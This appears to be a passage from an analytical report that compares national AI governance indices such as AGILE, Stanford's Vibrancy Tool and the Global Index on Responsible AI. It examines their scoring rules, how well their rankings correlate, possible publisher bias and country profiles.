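Suppose a country's only law on a topic would earn all 16 points but loses 1.6 because it exempts defence. If the government has taken no action to carry out the law, the country scores 14.4 out of 22, or 65 on the 100-point scale. With three such actions, it scores 93. A training workshop adds as many points as an independent oversight body, so the index favours governments that take several small actions over those that take one difficult one. The index also gives drafts much less credit than AGILE does. Without any government action, a draft earns at most 3 of the 22 points, or 14 out of 100, compared with 50 in AGILE.

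Because the 22-point maximum is fixed, adding countries to the index would not change these policy scores. Policy has a weight of 60%, background conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and civil society engagement 10%. Each policy topic therefore determines 3% or 4% of the score before any penalty. These weights favour governments that have written rules on many subjects. They give little credit to a country whose civil society groups are active while its government does nothing.

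The penalty for unacceptable uses of AI comes last. One documented case reduces the score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. A country with 70 points would lose 2.8 points for the first case, 0.7 for the fourth, and none for any after that.

This index also has a published test of how much its ranking depends on such choices. Statisticians recalculated it in 47 ways, changing the normalisation, the weights and the type of average. Geometric averages changed the ranking most, particularly when the three pillars had equal weights. These averages multiply scores together, which makes it harder for a strong score to offset a weak one.

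Norway stayed first in every version used for the published ranges. Latvia, ranked 9th, ranged from 8th to 23rd, and Pakistan, ranked 51st, ranged from 50th to 71st. These ranges understate the uncertainty because they leave out the geometric averages and each country's most extreme results. About a third of countries moved more than ten places under methods fairly similar to the official one.

AGILE's methodology includes no equivalent test, so readers can't tell whether China would stay ahead of the United States under another reasonable method. Zeng has since co-led a study that avoids this problem by using broad tiers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for risks from the most capable AI. It reports, for example, that about a quarter of the countries had relatively stable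 arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and it warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Tiers hide small differences between countries, but a difference of less than a point in AGILE may come from the method anyway.

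## Whether the country rankings agree

The rankings agree fairly well about the United States and the United Kingdom, and much less well about China.

### Where countries stand

The first table compares three rankings. The AGILE ranking is from the 2024 edition, which covered 14 countries with data up to 2023. That makes it the closest match to the 2024 release of Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, which uses 2023 data. *AI Family Integration Index (AFII)* (2025) lists the top ten from that Stanford release. The third ranking is the index that Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published in July 2026, with data up to May of that year.

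| Country | AGILE 2024 | Vibrancy Tool 2024 | Fudan index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 10 | Outside top 8 |
| Canada | 4 | Outside top 10 | 4 |
| Germany | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Japan | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| France | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9 (tied) | 5 | Outside top 8 |
| India | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Brazil | 13 | Outside top 10 | Outside top 8 |
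| South Korea | Not covered | 7 | Outside top 8 |

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, gives the places of four of these countries in seven rankings, including AGILE's 2025 edition. Two of the rankings are new here: the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which assesses how well a society could adapt to AI, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology generally. The numbers in brackets show each country's place among the four.

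| Index and edition | United States | China | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE 2025 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 5 (3) | 34 (4) |
| Vibrancy Tool 2024 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Tortoise 2024 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) | 10 (4) |
| Oxford Insights 2024 | 1 (1) | 23 (3) | 5 (2) | 45 (4) |
| IMF 2023 | 3 (1) | 29 (3) | 12 (2) | 65 (4) |
| OECD Going Digital 2025 | 5 (1) | 11 (2) | 15 (3) | 25 (4) |
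| Global Index on Responsible AI 2024 | 5 (2) | 32 (4) | 4 (1) | 25 (3) |

The table corrects two errors in the paper. The paper lists the United States 17th in the Vibrancy Tool, although the American score is far above that of China, which it lists second. It also dates the Oxford Insights data to 2023, but China's 23rd place comes from the 2024 edition. In the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues keep the United States first, move China up to 8th and rank Canada 12th.

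### Why the ranks need a common set

Levy Yeyati measures how much the indices disagree about a country by subtracting its best rank from its worst. The difference is 61 places for India, 31 for China, 30 for Estonia, 12 for the United Kingdom and 4 for the United States.

Much of the spread in India's rankings comes from the indices covering different numbers of countries. The Vibrancy Tool covers 36, so India could not have ranked 65th there. Re-ranking only the four countries that every index covers removes this effect. Among these four, India comes last in six of the seven indices and third in the other. The indices disagree mainly about China, which ranges from first to last.

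Comparing only four countries does not show how many countries rank between the United Kingdom and India. There are 28 in AGILE and none in the Vibrancy Tool.

### Two rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two orderings match:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. A result of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

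The Vibrancy Tool consists mainly of capacity measures. Nine countries appear in both its 2024 top ten and the 2024 AGILE Index, for which Zeng and colleagues report all the scores. The comparison below ranks only these nine against each other on each index.

| Country | AGILE | Vibrancy Tool | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Singapore | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Germany | 4 | 7 | 9 |
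| United Kingdom | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Japan | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| France | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| India | 9 | 4 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 88, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 88) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 528/720, or about 0.27. That is weak agreement, and Singapore and India account for 61 of the 88. Population probably explains a good part of the disagreement, since for many quantities AGILE gives half the weight to ratios. Stanford's ranking changes just as sharply when it adjusts for population. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* puts Luxembourg first in its per-capita ranking for 2023.

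The correlation probably understates how well the two indices agree overall, because all nine countries were in Stanford's top ten. Adding countries that do poorly on both indices would tend to raise it.

The rank correlation between AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI can be calculated from the four countries in the second table. AGILE's 2025 order is China, the United States, the United Kingdom, India. The 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI has the order United Kingdom, United States, India, China. The ranks differ by 3 for China, 0 for the United States, 2 for the United Kingdom and 1 for India, so Σd² is 14 and ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

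The correlation of −0.4 is weak evidence, because four countries can be put in 24 different orders and nine of those would give −0.4 or lower by chance. With AGILE's 2024 order, in which the United States is ahead of China, Σd² falls to 10 and the correlation is 0. The two countries were only 0.2 points apart in 2025 (70.1 for China and 69.9 for the United States), so a trivial difference in score moves the correlation from 0 to −0.4. The four countries do clearly show that the two indices rank China differently.

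### The Di Tella study

Levy Yeyati's own correlations use more countries, with each covering all those that two indices share. They are Pearson correlations, which compare scores instead of ranks. The average is 0.47 for the five older indices (Oxford Insights, Tortoise, Stanford, the IMF and the OECD's digital toolkit) and falls to 0.33 when AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI are added. A correlation of 0.4 means that one index accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other.

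The correlations behind the averages vary widely between pairs of indices. Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.93, and Tortoise and Stanford at 0.88, but Tortoise and the OECD toolkit correlate at only 0.05. AGILE correlates at 0.72 with the IMF and 0.50 with Oxford Insights. The Global Index on Responsible AI correlates negatively with Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, at −0.44. So the indices seem to form at least two clusters, one for the size of a country's AI sector and one for the quality of its institutions, with AGILE closer to the second.

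The 0.88 correlation may partly reflect how far the United States leads in both indices, because a few extreme scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. Tortoise gives the United States 100 points, China 54 and the United Kingdom 30. The pairs of indices also cover different sets of countries, and correlations tend to be lower among countries that are more alike. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that differences in coverage and edition dates may explain some of the disagreement.

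The paper's correlations by topic are more informative for AGILE. The index's development pillar correlates at 0.84 with Oxford Insights' measure of innovation, 0.78 with the IMF's, and 0.68 with Tortoise's measure of research and development. Agreement on governance is much less consistent. AGILE's instruments pillar correlates at 0.73 with Tortoise's score for government strategy, but at only 0.15 with Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics. It correlates at 0.60 with the Global Index on Responsible AI's score for government actions and at 0.27 with its score for government frameworks, although frameworks are closer to what AGILE counts. Different teams can roughly agree on how much AI a country has, partly because their data overlap, but they don't agree on what good AI governance is.

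Levy Yeyati offers five explanations for the disagreement:

1. The indices define AI and readiness differently. Stanford emphasises research, while Oxford Insights asks whether a government could put AI to use.
2. They measure what is easy to count. Kenya's mobile money services and Brazil's community health technology hardly register, and documents in Spanish or Portuguese are easier to miss than documents in English.
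3. They lag behind the technology, and by different amounts, because they use data from different years.
4. They apply one yardstick to countries with very different needs. A tool that works offline may be worth more to a poor rural area than another chatbot, but it earns little credit.
5. They build in political assumptions about what kind of AI is desirable, and governments then "invest for the index". Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy, for instance, aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI.

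The first explanation has the most support in the data, but it can't account for all the disagreement. Even the measures of innovation and research, which should be similar, correlate at only 0.58 on average across six of the indices. Different data and dates could account for that. The second half of the fifth explanation concerns how rankings affect governments and doesn't explain why rankings differ. The paper does not test the five explanations against one another, so how much each contributes is unknown.

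Estonia is the clearest of its country examples. It ranks 2nd in the OECD's digital toolkit and 5th in the IMF's index, where its well-developed online government helps it. It ranks 32nd of 36 in the Vibrancy Tool, which counts research and investment, because a small country has little of either. Uruguay similarly does well on digital public services and less well on measures that include patents.

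The paper also argues for a new index designed around Latin America, which it says existing rankings undervalue. In its regressions, Latin American countries score about 10 points lower on AGILE than their income would predict. This gap is equally consistent with undervaluation and with a real lag in governance.

### How China can be both first and 32nd

Levy Yeyati writes that China does well in research but "scores poorly in governance". This is true of the Global Index on Responsible AI, where China scored 35.3 points in 2024 and the United Kingdom 73.1, but not of AGILE, where the same paper lists China first.

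The two indices count different things as governance. AI development makes up a quarter of the AGILE score, and China and the United States together have about 60% of the publications, active researchers and large AI systems in the 40 countries. The effectiveness pillar also raises China's score. According to Zeng and colleagues, China produced half of the influential open models they counted and about a quarter of the papers on AI governance, and its public is unusually positive about AI. In the 2024 edition, China scored 82 on this pillar, the highest of the 14 countries.

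None of this earns points in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures rules and actions that protect people's rights. Adeleke and colleagues describe an earlier weighting, from before the present three pillars, that gave 80% to government frameworks and actions and 20% to non-state actors. A country with many state rules but little independent civil society would lose points in the Global Index that it would not lose in AGILE.

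In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues place China towards the lower end for general readiness to govern. But that dimension is only an eighth of the total, so China's strong results on other dimensions outweigh it.

Iida and colleagues believe that even 8th place understates China's capabilities, because its government publishes little about its initiatives and outsiders have limited access to data on how it uses AI. This argument is stronger for capacity than for rights, because a government's failure to disclose how it uses AI on its citizens is itself a weakness in governance.

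### Do publishers favour their own country?

The AGILE Index, which is Chinese, put the United States first in 2024. China and the United States swapped places in 2025, which the index attributes mainly to American policy on AI legislation. Ranking China first invites suspicion of bias, but this record is mixed evidence for it.

Other Chinese publishers have put the United States first. In the Fudan index, it leads China by 77.5 points to 71.4. Its lead is much larger, 78.44 to 60.49, in the Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produces with Peking University. The United States has come first in all seven years of that index, according to *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 Released* (Liu, 2026). By contrast, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade press, puts China first and the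 United States tenth.

These results are evidence against the theory that Chinese institutions always rank China first, but they don't rule out bias, which can raise a country's score without putting it first. The American lead in computing power and investment is so large that an index that didn't reflect it would lose credibility. A publisher who wanted to favor China could do so less visibly by choosing indicators on which China scores well.

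The Fudan index shows how this could happen. It gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, and the full report says openly that this framework closely matches the ideas on AI governance that China promotes. Inclusiveness covers open models, support for many languages, and digital aid to developing countries. China ranks first in it with 75.1 points, while the United States has 60.4. Without the inclusiveness score, the United States would lead China by about 13 points on average (83.2 to 70.2) instead of 6.

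Several other indicators also favor China. It ranks first in 12 of the 37, including renewable energy capacity and the number of connected devices, which tend to be higher in large countries and are only loosely related to governing AI.

But an indicator can favour a country and still be worth including. Most people live in developing countries, and it is reasonable to measure whether they can afford and use AI. The Fudan team argues that existing indices reflect the outlook of rich countries by emphasising technical and economic strength. An index that weights private investment heavily does favour the United States, so the suspicion applies to publishers everywhere.

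Bias could also enter AGILE unintentionally. A team in Beijing will probably find and understand Chinese policy documents more easily than Peruvian or Turkish ones, and if researchers miss a document, the country gets a zero on a yes-or-no indicator. Having researchers elsewhere score the same countries independently would test for this bias much better than looking at which country ranked first. The top two countries are 0.2 points apart, so on most of the yes-or-no indicators, changing a single answer would be enough to reverse their order.

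The United States ranked first in the 2024 AGILE Index and China second, but a report from Beijing published by Asia News Network was headlined *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024).

### Profiles instead of ranks

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* argues that the value of the AGILE Index "isn't in ranking countries, but in revealing the gaps". A government can act on a finding that it has a strategy but no body to carry it out, whereas it learns little from being ranked 20th.

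In Levy Yeyati's calculations, AGILE's instruments pillar correlates at only 0.29 with its effectiveness pillar and at −0.34 with its governance environment pillar. Countries that do well on one pillar often don't do well on another, so it is hard to tell from a country's total score where it is strong or weak.

Zeng and colleagues sort the 40 countries into four types by their pillar scores:

| Type | Pattern | Examples |
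|---|---|---|
| All-round Leaders | High and fairly even scores on all four pillars | United States, China, Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Governance Overachievers | Strong environment and instruments, weaker development and effectiveness | France, South Korea, Canada |
| Governance Shortfallers | AI development ahead of governance instruments | Ireland, Israel, New Zealand |
| Foundation Seekers | Lower scores on all four, especially development and instruments | India, South Africa |

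The types are more useful than ranks for a government deciding what to do next. By this account, Israel and India both need more governance instruments, but India also has to build an advanced AI sector, which Israel already has.

The group names are not entirely neutral. "Overachiever" makes it sound like a success that France's rules are ahead of its industry, but this is also a mismatch if governance should match development, as the index's founding principle holds. The groups can also change between editions. In 2024, the team put the United States, China and the United Kingdom in a separate type because they scored low on governance environment. A year later, it described the same three as even across all the pillars.

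Averages by income group show a similar pattern on a larger scale. The 2024 edition compared nine high-income countries with the five original BRICS members, and the 2025 edition compares high-income with middle-income countries.

| Group | Development | Environment | Instruments | Effectiveness | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income, 2025 | 48 | 71 | 58 | 43 | 55 |
| Middle-income, 2025 | 24 | 72 | 38 | 46 | 45 |
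| High-income, 2024 | 58 | 65 | 72 | 44 | 60 |
| BRICS, 2024 | 30 | 55 | 50 | 51 | 47 |

Rich countries' 10-point lead in 2025 comes from the development and instruments pillars. If the index left out development and averaged only the three governance pillars, the lead would be about 5 points (57 to 52), so about half of their lead in this governance index comes from having more AI.

The high-income group led by 9 points on governance environment in 2024, but that lead had disappeared by 2025. The countries in both groups changed, so this doesn't show that poorer countries caught up.

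Profiles are also easy to misread. According to the World Economic Forum article, AGILE shows middle-income countries trailing high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their ability to implement regulation. But the largest gap between the two groups on any pillar is 24 points. The gap on the instruments pillar is 20 points, and that pillar measures whether rules exist, not whether anyone implements them. The article also attributes the high scores of Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea partly to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision. AGILE counted sandboxes in 2024, but its 2025 indicators don't include them.
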